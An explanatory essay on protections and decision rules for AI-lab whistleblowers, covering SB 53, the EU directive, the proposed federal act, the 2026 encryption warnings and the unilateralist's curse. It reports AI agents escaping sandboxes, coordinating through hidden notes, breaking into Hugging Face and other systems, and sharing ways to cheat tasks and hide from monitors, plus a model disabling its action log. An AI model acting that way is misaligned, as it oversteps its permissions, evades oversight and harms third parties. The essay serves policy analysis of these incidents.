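The Defend Trade Secrets Act provides the federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations. It covers employees who report to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, either directly or through an intermediary. It does not cover reports to officials of foreign governments or the European Union. The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so it does not excuse someone who broke into a system to get the evidence, and it does not protect anyone's job.

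Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report a suspected violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or to a manager with the power to deal with it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes this as the most important existing protection for frontier-lab staff, because most of them work in California.

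SB 53, the state's AI safety law, adds protection for some reports of danger. It covers employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the lab who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

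- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

This part of the law therefore doesn't protect an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties. LawAI notes that an early version of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but the final version does not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

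SB 53 includes protections against information hazards. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a rival cannot get them through a records request. The attorney general can still share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the lab's security and national security.

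The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the union's main AI law. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and others who learned of a breach through their work. If they meet its conditions, their report is lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

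The directive comes closest to the deadline that computer-security researchers use. A person who has reported to the authorities may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Someone who reasonably believes that a breach presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public may go public at once. But the directive works through European employment law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but probably cannot rely on the directive to get their job back. The American immunity also would not cover the trade secrets in the report.

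### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Most of these gaps would shrink if Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and contractors in any role. They could report three things:

1. A violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI.
2. A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
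3. An AI security vulnerability, which means a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

The last category protects a report about an unguarded server holding model weights, even if no law required the lab to guard it. It would not protect every security report. Heron's trick with the log let the model escape monitoring but did not help anyone take the model, so the employee would have to describe it as a danger that managers had failed to respond to.

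An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Employees could not sign these rights away. But the bill protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, so how an employee obtained or copied the evidence could be disputed.

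In 2026, the labs took their cryptography findings to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The bill might not protect an employee who took the same findings to the same offices. Its list of recipients includes the appropriate regulatory official, the attorney general, regulatory and law-enforcement agencies, and Congress, but the NSA is an intelligence agency and CAISI has no regulatory powers. SB 53's phrase "a federal authority" is more likely to include both offices, but SB 53 covers few employees.

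The bill is still in the Senate committee that received it on the day of its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The defence bill was evidently still open in early October, when the US Chamber of Commerce sent its views to the leaders of the armed services committees (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Neither the bill nor the amendment will protect anyone unless Congress enacts it.

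Congress could also remove whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law displaced SB 53's whistleblower section without adequately replacing it, some California employees would have less protection.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | Outside recipients |
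|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | Suspected violation of law | US officials and lawyers, in confidence |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies |
| SB 53 | Employees with safety-incident duties | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities |
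| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, neglected dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | AI Office, national authorities, sometimes the public |

### A danger that breaks no law

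In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a routine test shows that users can prompt a lab's new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the lab releases the model with added safeguards that employees believe are easy to get around. In their version, the lab also misrepresents its test results, which might break consumer-protection law. Suppose instead that the lab says nothing about the results.

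An employee who reports this confidentially is not reporting a suspected violation of law, so neither the trade-secret immunity nor section 1102.5 applies. SB 53 probably does not help either. The expected damage is far below $1 billion. An attack on hospitals might injure more than 50 people, but a person directing the model might count as human oversight, which would take the case outside the law's definition. The lab could fire the employee and sue over any trade secrets in the report. The federal bill would probably protect the same report, because the danger is specific and the lab has failed to deal with it.

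The employee may still find a violation by checking the lab's conduct against its own promises. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the lab wrote in its framework that outside experts would attack the safeguards before every release, and managers skipped that step, the lab has probably broken state law. Section 1102.5 then protects the report whichever team the employee works on, and the trade-secret immunity applies too. The same approach may work in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to adequately protect the models. It works less well for a model the lab uses only internally, since the act mainly covers models on the European market.

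Some states have broader laws. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to LawAI. Sayidali and colleagues say New York's protections also go beyond reports of legal violations. But they doubt that existing law would clearly have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government, so the person best placed to prevent it might have had to risk their job.

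### LawAI's proposals

LawAI accepts that a whistleblower law can protect too many disclosures. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a competitor's model weights and algorithmic secrets by hiring an employee who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Such a law could also protect someone who published a dangerous capability in enough detail for criminals or foreign states to reproduce it.

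LawAI proposes protecting employees who report any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The proposal would also protect contractors and outside testers, who may see risks that the staff miss. If labs feared for their trade secrets, Congress could protect only reports made to one designated office or hotline that was equipped to handle them securely. LawAI suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

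LawAI also wants the law to override any contract that waives these rights, because a broad confidentiality agreement can block even a confidential report. CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes a letter in which whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required advance approval for disclosures to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. SB 53 as enacted covers contracts as well as company policies, which fixes a weakness LawAI had found in the draft.

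A single protected office would be easier to secure than a dozen, but its failures would matter more. Suppose each office has a 40% chance of acting on a report and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. Telling two offices raises the chance that at least one acts to 64% and the chance of a leak to about 10%. With three, the chances are 78% and 14%. Whether telling a second office is worth the risk depends on how much damage a leak would do. It nearly always is for a report about conduct, but it may not be for a working recipe for a pathogen. In that case, the employee would do better to tell one office everything and the second only that the report exists.

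### Can officials keep the secret?

Secrets told only to the government can still leak. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' accounts of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have gained access to the documents. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary, whose department now houses CAISI. An office that collected warnings from every frontier lab would also attract hackers, because they could learn each lab's worst weakness in one place.

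Reporting a secret to an agency adds less risk than the agency's own chance of being hacked, because thieves may be able to get the same information from the lab. Suppose hackers have a 10% chance of stealing a secret from the lab within a year and a 3% chance of stealing it from the agency. Reporting it raises the total risk from 10% to 12.7%. The increase is larger if the employee's report gathers scattered facts into one clear document, because a thief then doesn't have to piece them together. An employee can reduce this risk by describing the most dangerous part in person, or by saying where in the lab's records an investigator can find it.

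Officials also leak on purpose, as a congressional aide did with Zatko's complaint. An agency cannot suppress a disclosure made to Congress, but many people in a congressional office will read it, and some of them benefit from publicity.

### Will they understand the warning and act on it?

In May 2000 the financial analyst Harry Markopolos told the SEC that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was probably running a fraud. He sent more evidence over the following years, including a long list of warning signs in 2005. SEC staff investigated but missed the fraud, partly because they had too little experience with the trading methods Madoff claimed to use. The fraud continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008. If Markopolos had published his analysis in 2000 instead of taking it privately to the SEC, some investors might have kept their money.

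A report about a model's hidden reasoning would be harder to check than Madoff's trades. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most capable models for dangers and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. A lawyer in a state attorney general's office could investigate a skipped safety test by asking for the records, but would need outside help to decide whether a new training method was dangerous. Reports about a lab's conduct are therefore the easiest for most officials to judge, and they are also the safest to publish.

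Confidentiality also hides official inaction. If a newspaper ignores a tip, the employee notices and can try another paper, but an employee who reports to an agency may hear nothing for months and not know whether officials are investigating, have dismissed the report or have never read it. The EU directive requires authorities to give feedback, normally within three months. SB 53 requires the largest labs to send monthly updates to employees who use their anonymous internal channels, but it gives no similar right to those who report to the attorney general.

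### When the government wants the capability

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235. They sent a memorandum to the British government and told no one else. Germany seems never to have learned of it, so in one respect the secrecy worked. But the British government set up a committee that concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report persuaded the Americans to move much faster on their own bomb program. By that autumn Soviet spies in London had passed the committee's findings to Moscow.

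Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb and thought the best answer was to have one too, so they would not have called this a failure. But an employee who reports a capability in the hope that somebody will restrain it should consider that the report can have a race effect even if it stays secret. A defence ministry that learns that a model can find unknown flaws in foreign networks may ask for access. A government that learns how close its labs are to automating AI research may decide that a rival state is just as close, and tell its own labs to hurry.

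The risk depends on what the employee reports. No government wants a model that deceives its operators or a server that thieves can break into. But officials have mixed motives about a capability useful for spying or war, and the agency best able to judge it is often the one that would use it most.

### The encryption warnings of 2026

The 2026 cryptography findings are the best test so far of what happens when the government learns of a dangerous AI capability in secret. That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei says the administration asked them to pause partly because it feared China would steal the work. Unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and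 Google's had almost stopped by November.

The secret held for months, though rumours spread before the announcement. By late November people were speculating that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. The answer has large consequences for encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA's public warning of December 2 cited private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology companies backed it. The agency also issued guidelines for replacing the older encryption.

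This is what supporters of confidential disclosure hope for. The details reached an agency that could understand them and then tell the public to replace the older encryption, without telling anyone how to attack it. The labs could also prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. There is no public evidence that anyone used the weaknesses while the government kept them secret.

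But the delay may have done harm that is not yet visible. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decode them years later, once it has a method. A bank or hospital that learned of the problem in December rather than the summer had sent several more months of messages under the old encryption. It is uncertain whether a summer warning would have made many organisations switch sooner, since governments had been urging them for years to replace the old systems because of the threat from quantum computers.

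The vagueness of the warning also caused trouble. According to Caputo and colleagues, even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was because the official notices differed in tone, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. Three days later a US official assured people they did not need to hoard food. Officials and the labs were trying not to help attackers, but a little more information about which systems were at risk, and how soon, might have prevented some of the alarm.

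### A secret regulator

The same reporting suggests that the government does much more with what it learns. VandeHei says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name his sources, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that The Next Web had not independently verified his report.

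If the report is right, it weakens the common objection to confidential disclosure that the US government has no power to stop a lab. Officials apparently found a way to hold back models without a public rule requiring the labs to obey. A well-founded warning from an employee could lead to the same result.

It also shows that the public does not learn which models officials rejected, what standard they applied, or whether their reasons concerned safety, intelligence or something else. A lab that disagreed could not appeal to a published rule, and an employee who had reported a model could not tell whether it was among those held back. VandeHei, who calls the government's handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive, says it is unclear why the administration keeps this heavier regulation hidden.

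The NSA's proposed rules have met more resistance. Besides the clearances and the first look at findings, the rules could limit commercial users' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large technology companies and independent experts argue that controls on research would themselves harm national security. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The labs' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for a similar point, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The labs have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but they published it while accepting limits on their own work.

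A frightened government may therefore respond to a secret warning by restricting the people who look for dangers. If researchers stop looking for weaknesses, defenders will learn of fewer, while a foreign lab under no such restriction keeps going. That harm does not make the original reports a mistake, but an employee overlooks it by assuming that a confidential warning has no side effects.

### What the case does not test

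Companies made these disclosures, with no known involvement by a whistleblower. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer officials their researchers, computers and records. They say they consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when". They also had little to fear from reporting a weakness in mathematics that was nobody's fault, and doing so made them look responsible.

A lone employee who accused a lab of hiding the same weakness would have had none of these advantages. Officials would have had to decide whether to believe one person over a company they relied on for information. Finding a flaw in a widely used code is not illegal, and keeping quiet about it may not be either, in which case the employee would have had no immunity for revealing the method. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have applied, because the main danger came from people who might use the method, not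 from a model acting alone.

The case is good evidence that the US government can keep a technical secret for months and act on it, but much weaker evidence about whether officials would act against a lab that wanted to be left alone.

### Limiting what a verifier learns

Someone who checks a warning does not always need to learn the secret. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. The obvious measurement would have revealed details of bomb design, so they developed equipment that took the measurement behind an "information barrier" and showed inspectors only a red or green light. The work ended in 2002 and the system never went into regular use, partly because each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

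A lab could let an official check a claim in much the same way:

1. The lab publishes or deposits a digital fingerprint of the model, so that it cannot later substitute another one.
2. The official writes a test, such as whether the model can stop the log that records its actions.
3. The lab's own computers run the test in a sealed environment that both sides have inspected.
4. The official receives only the result, and the model's weights and the lab's methods never leave the building.

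Cryptography may eventually replace the sealed environment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a lab could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the model. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could do this for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per run, a safety test with a thousand runs would take more than ten days on the same equipment, and frontier models are far larger.

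Even yes-or-no answers leak information if the official can ask enough questions. Suppose a lab wants to hide what percentage of its computing power goes to a new training method. An official can find the figure to the nearest percentage point in seven questions by asking whether it is above 50%, then above 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and so on. Both sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

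These methods need the lab's cooperation, so an employee cannot set one up alone. But the employee can tell an official which test to order and what an honest result should look like, without revealing the commands, the code or the training method. An official who has never heard of Heron would not think to ask whether a model can flood a log server, and a lab that wanted to hide the fault could pass other tests.

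## How can an insider weigh the harms against the benefits?

An employee who has worked out who might receive a warning and how to redact it still has to decide whether to send it. Silence can also do harm, though it can feel like the cautious choice because nobody will trace a later disaster back to someone who kept quiet. OpenAI's troubles with its own agents in 2026 give some idea of how large that harm can be.

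### The Hugging Face break-in

That May, OpenAI was training research models to work through tasks by themselves with software tools. It ran these agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many of them had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another. But they could download software packages through a service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by what they had read in the notes.

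A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated found the message board but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who handled that failure did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, and testing resumed on July 7.

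Agents were back on the internet the next day. They were taking a very hard hacking test and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between July 11 and 13 they broke in, using previously unknown flaws and passwords and access keys left exposed online, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Keeping quiet about the early signs therefore did not even protect the company's secrets.

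Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it first detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and came forward on July 21. Critics have treated the five-day gap between the two announcements as reluctance. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, stresses that OpenAI spoke only after its victim had. If OpenAI's dates are right, the harmful delay was the six weeks between late May and the start of the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

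Someone on the team that saw the message board in May could have pressed the head of security about it without revealing anything to rivals or criminals. If managers had refused to listen, a public statement that agents had found a way to talk to each other and reach the internet might have had a small race effect, because it would have hinted at what the models could do. Publishing the flaws in Artifactory would have been much more harmful, because other companies use the software too. OpenAI reported one of the flaws privately to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on July 6.

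The eventual disclosure may have helped other labs look for the same problem. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Incidents OpenAI disclosed late

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a September 4 Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter, reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki for programmers. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents, some of which shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide from human monitors. People familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted staff who wanted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It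 also said that the wiki activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated.

OpenAI then confirmed the wiki incident without saying when it had learned of it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company compared the incident to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry lacked a standard for reporting them. The lack of a standard is a reason to be unsure what to publish, but it has nothing to do with information hazards, since rivals already know that agents can edit a wiki. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. The company did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

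In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new reporting framework. A month later its disclosure page listed 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Some of the delay occurred because OpenAI did not discover three of the four newest cases until August or September, so no insider could have disclosed them before then. Sam Altman said there would be more disclosures but that none of the incidents was as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

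California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the rest, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and created a disclosure framework. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. If California's figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents. The others may all be trivial, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

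### What earlier AI whistleblowers achieved

Speaking up has sometimes worked quickly. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, putting at risk shares worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. The agreement also forbade signers to reveal its existence, so outsiders had not known how far it went. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Vox published an investigation on May 17, and the next day Altman said OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. The company then dropped such clauses from its standard exit agreement, and Anthropic later said it had removed similar ones.

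His influence on the law is harder to establish. In its case study, AIWI credits the affair with influencing both SB 53 and the proposed federal whistleblower act, but in a summary of its case studies it calls the direct link unknown. Legislators had other reasons to act, and California was already working on an earlier AI bill with whistleblower provisions.

AIWI studied five other technology workers who spoke under their own names, and found that the company changed something in every case. For example, after Shane Jones complained about violent and sexual images from Microsoft's image generator, Microsoft updated some of its safety features. These results overstate how often whistleblowing works, because AIWI chose its 22 named and anonymous cases from more than 70, and a warning that achieves nothing is less likely to become well known. Whistleblowers can also suffer even when they succeed.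 Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla and received about £10,000, but he is still out of work.

Anonymous disclosures have had effects too. In 2025 someone leaked a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about it. But anonymity may not last. AIWI cites a 2026 report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email to work out who could have leaked a story.

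As AIWI describes them, these disclosures were about contracts, managers' decisions and unsafe products, and none gave a competitor a method for building better models. They are good evidence that a warning with little information hazard can have some benefit. An insider whose evidence is a training method or a working attack has no comparable past cases to learn from and must rely much more on estimates.

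### A rule for comparing the options

A simple formula makes those estimates explicit:

value = (chance that the recipient acts × harm averted) − harm done by disclosure

The insider compares disclosure with silence, which has a value of zero. The harm averted is only what would have happened without the warning. If the lab would have fixed a fault within a month anyway, the employee can count at most one month of danger as averted. The harm done covers everyone outside the lab who suffers because of the disclosure, including through a lost head start or a race effect.

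In this invented example, the danger would do 100 units of harm if nobody dealt with it.

| Option | Chance the recipient acts | Harm done by disclosure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | – | 0 | 0 |
| Full publication | 50% | 35 | 15 |
| Redacted publication | 40% | 8 | 32 |
| Report to a regulator only | 20% | 2 | 18 |
| Report to a more responsive regulator | 40% | 2 | 38 |

Full publication persuades the most people but is the worst of the disclosure options, because the extra details raise the chance of action by only ten percentage points and add 27 units of harm. A redacted publication is better than a confidential report unless the regulator has more than a 34% chance of acting.

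The other estimates would have to be wrong by much more to change the ranking. Full publication would rank above the redacted version only if its harm were below 18 instead of 35, or if its chance of success were above 67%. An employee with a week to improve these numbers should therefore spend it finding out whether the regulator has ever acted on a report like this one and whether it employs anyone who could understand the evidence.

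The best choice also depends on the size of the danger. With the less responsive regulator, and the harm from each disclosure unchanged, silence is best if the danger is below 10 units, a confidential report from 10 to 30, and a redacted publication from 30 to 270. Full publication is best only above 270 units, which is nearly eight times the harm from publishing everything.

The employee can also combine two options by going to the regulator first and publishing a redacted warning if nothing happens. If waiting costs nothing, and the public warning still has a 40% chance of working, the value is:

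18 + 0.8 × 32 = 43.6

That beats every option in the table. But some of the harm may happen during the wait. If only half of it is still avoidable by the time the employee publishes, the value falls to 27.6, and it would have been better to publish at once. Going to the regulator first is the better choice as long as at least 64% of the harm is still avoidable afterwards. An employee who sets a deadline for the regulator is implicitly judging how much of the harm will still be avoidable when it passes.

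No one could defend these numbers under close questioning. The formula is useful mainly because it makes an employee who says "it's too dangerous to publish" specify how dangerous publication would be, to whom, and compared with what.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each employee weighs the harms and benefits honestly, the group may disclose too much, because any one of them can publish a secret and the others cannot undo it. If 13 people at a lab know a secret that it would be a mistake to publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

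Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). A similar problem arises in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's worth. In their model, unselfish and unbiased people each estimate an act's value to everyone, with some random error, and act if the estimate is positive. When the true value is −1 and the errors are typically about 1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is about half.

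They propose three remedies. The obvious one is for the people who could take the action to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But an employee may not know who else has the secret, and telling colleagues more about it can itself be hazardous.

People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. An employee about to publish can suppose that everyone else who knows the secret has considered publishing it and decided not to, then ask whether publishing still looks wise. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, a person should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. If such caution cut each of the 13 insiders' chance of a wrongful disclosure from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of them made one would fall from 49% to 12%.

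The remaining remedy is for the employee to leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote, even if they disagree with the result. If a vote is impossible, the employee can imagine one and act only if most of the others would agree. Even an arbitrary rule would help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting only the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though they don't expect anyone to adopt this rule.

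### Objections to the curse

The 49% figure depends on the insiders judging independently. In practice they have read the same memos and spent time together, so they may share mistaken beliefs and tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where they always are, the chance of a wrongful disclosure falls from 49% to 5%. But their agreement is then also weaker evidence. If 12 colleagues favour silence because they all trust the same manager, their agreement is worth no more to an employee than one opinion.

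Employers also promote silence by hiring people who seem discreet, binding them with contracts and paying them in shares that they may lose. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements before Kokotajlo refused, according to a forum post that AIWI cites. Their silence is weak evidence about whether they thought the public should know. An employee who imagines a vote among colleagues should therefore ask how those colleagues would vote if they had no money at stake.

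Bostrom and colleagues accept much of this. They admit that under their principle, Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access presumably opposed a leak. One possible remedy is to give affected outsiders a vote too. They also acknowledge that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the number of such acts closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that history is full of people who did good by acting alone and that those who urge inaction should point to specific harms. But it makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, and some lab secrets fall into such areas.

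A rule that everyone must agree before a disclosure has the opposite fault. If 13 people each have a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one of them blocks a disclosure that ought to happen is also 49%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such a veto as the same problem in reverse. Zack M. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to anyone who can stop a group from speaking. A manager who suppresses a warning alone is also acting unilaterally, and has as much reason as someone who discloses alone to wonder whether colleagues would agree.

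Institutions often limit the harm from the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, even though rivals may have rejected similar molecules, because later trials are meant to catch the dangerous ones. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. By the reasoning in his drug example, an over-optimistic employee does limited damage with a confidential report, because the recipients can check it before anything irreversible happens, whereas nobody can do this once a working attack is published.

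### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

An employee who waits can still disclose a secret later, whereas publishing it is irreversible. This gives silence an advantage that the table leaves out, provided that the employee is likely to learn something by waiting.

The harm of full publication is 35 in the table, an estimate the employee might have reached by thinking the harm equally likely to be 2 or 68. This example assumes that the only alternative is silence. Publishing at once has an expected value of 15. If an expert could tell the employee which figure was right, the employee would publish if the harm were 2, for a value of 48, and stay silent if it were 68, for a value of 0. The average is 24, which is 9 units more than publishing at once, so the expert's answer is worth waiting for unless the delay would reduce the expected value by more than 9.

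The effects of staying silent can also become irreversible. In late May, a warning about OpenAI's message board might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but by July 14 it could only have helped with the clean-up. An employee who keeps postponing a decision without expecting to learn anything new has in effect decided to say nothing.

### Bias and the burden of proof

People who estimate these harms usually have something to gain from the answer. An employee with unvested shares, a mortgage and friends on the team has an incentive to conclude that disclosure would be dangerous. One who has just lost an argument with a manager, or who likes the idea of being the person who warned the world, may conclude that it would be safe. Executives have an even stronger incentive to call disclosure dangerous, because it can get them sued or fired, so the tests for a pretext apply to them first.

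One protection is to write down the estimates before calculating the result, then check how much they would have to change to reverse it. In the example, a redacted warning is worse than silence only if its chance of success is below 8%, or if it does more than 40 units of harm. An employee whose estimate crosses either threshold should be able to explain why. It also helps to imagine the same facts at a rival lab. An employee who would want the rival's engineer to speak out probably needs a better reason than loyalty for keeping quiet.

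When the estimates are too uncertain to settle whether to disclose, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Labs tend to assume that whoever wants to disclose must prove it safe. That is reasonable for a pathogen recipe or an unrepaired flaw, where a mistake could cause enormous and permanent harm, but much less so for the date of a skipped test. The lab knows more than anyone about why such a fact might be dangerous, and it has the most to gain from hiding it, so it should have to explain the danger. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the kind of information, and different paragraphs of a single warning may need to meet different standards.

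### Rights, promises and complicity

Many philosophers would object that the formula treats a broken promise or a violated right as just another harm, which enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

After the attack on Hugging Face ended, telling the company who had broken in would have prevented some further harm, but most people would think it had a claim to be told even if telling it did no good. Its customers had a similar claim to know that someone had read their data. If those who are wronged have a right to learn of it, OpenAI needed a strong reason to withhold the facts, and it would not have been enough that disclosure would do slightly more harm than good.

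Rights can count against disclosure as well. The table subtracts 35 units of harm from 50 units of benefit, but the harm and the benefit may fall on different people. A published attack might injure hospital patients in one country and protect bank customers in another, and the patients never agreed to that exchange. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger some people for the benefit of others would rule out full publication here, even though its net value is positive. A redacted warning is easier to defend on this view because it gives potential attackers far less information to use.

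An employee who signed a confidentiality agreement has also made a promise, and on most accounts people should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, because otherwise nobody could rely on promises. But few people think a promise can oblige someone to help hide a serious danger to others. A promise is weaker still if the company obtained it by threatening to take back shares the employee had already earned. The lab has often made promises too, such as a published commitment to test its models, and its staff may be the only people who know when it breaks them.

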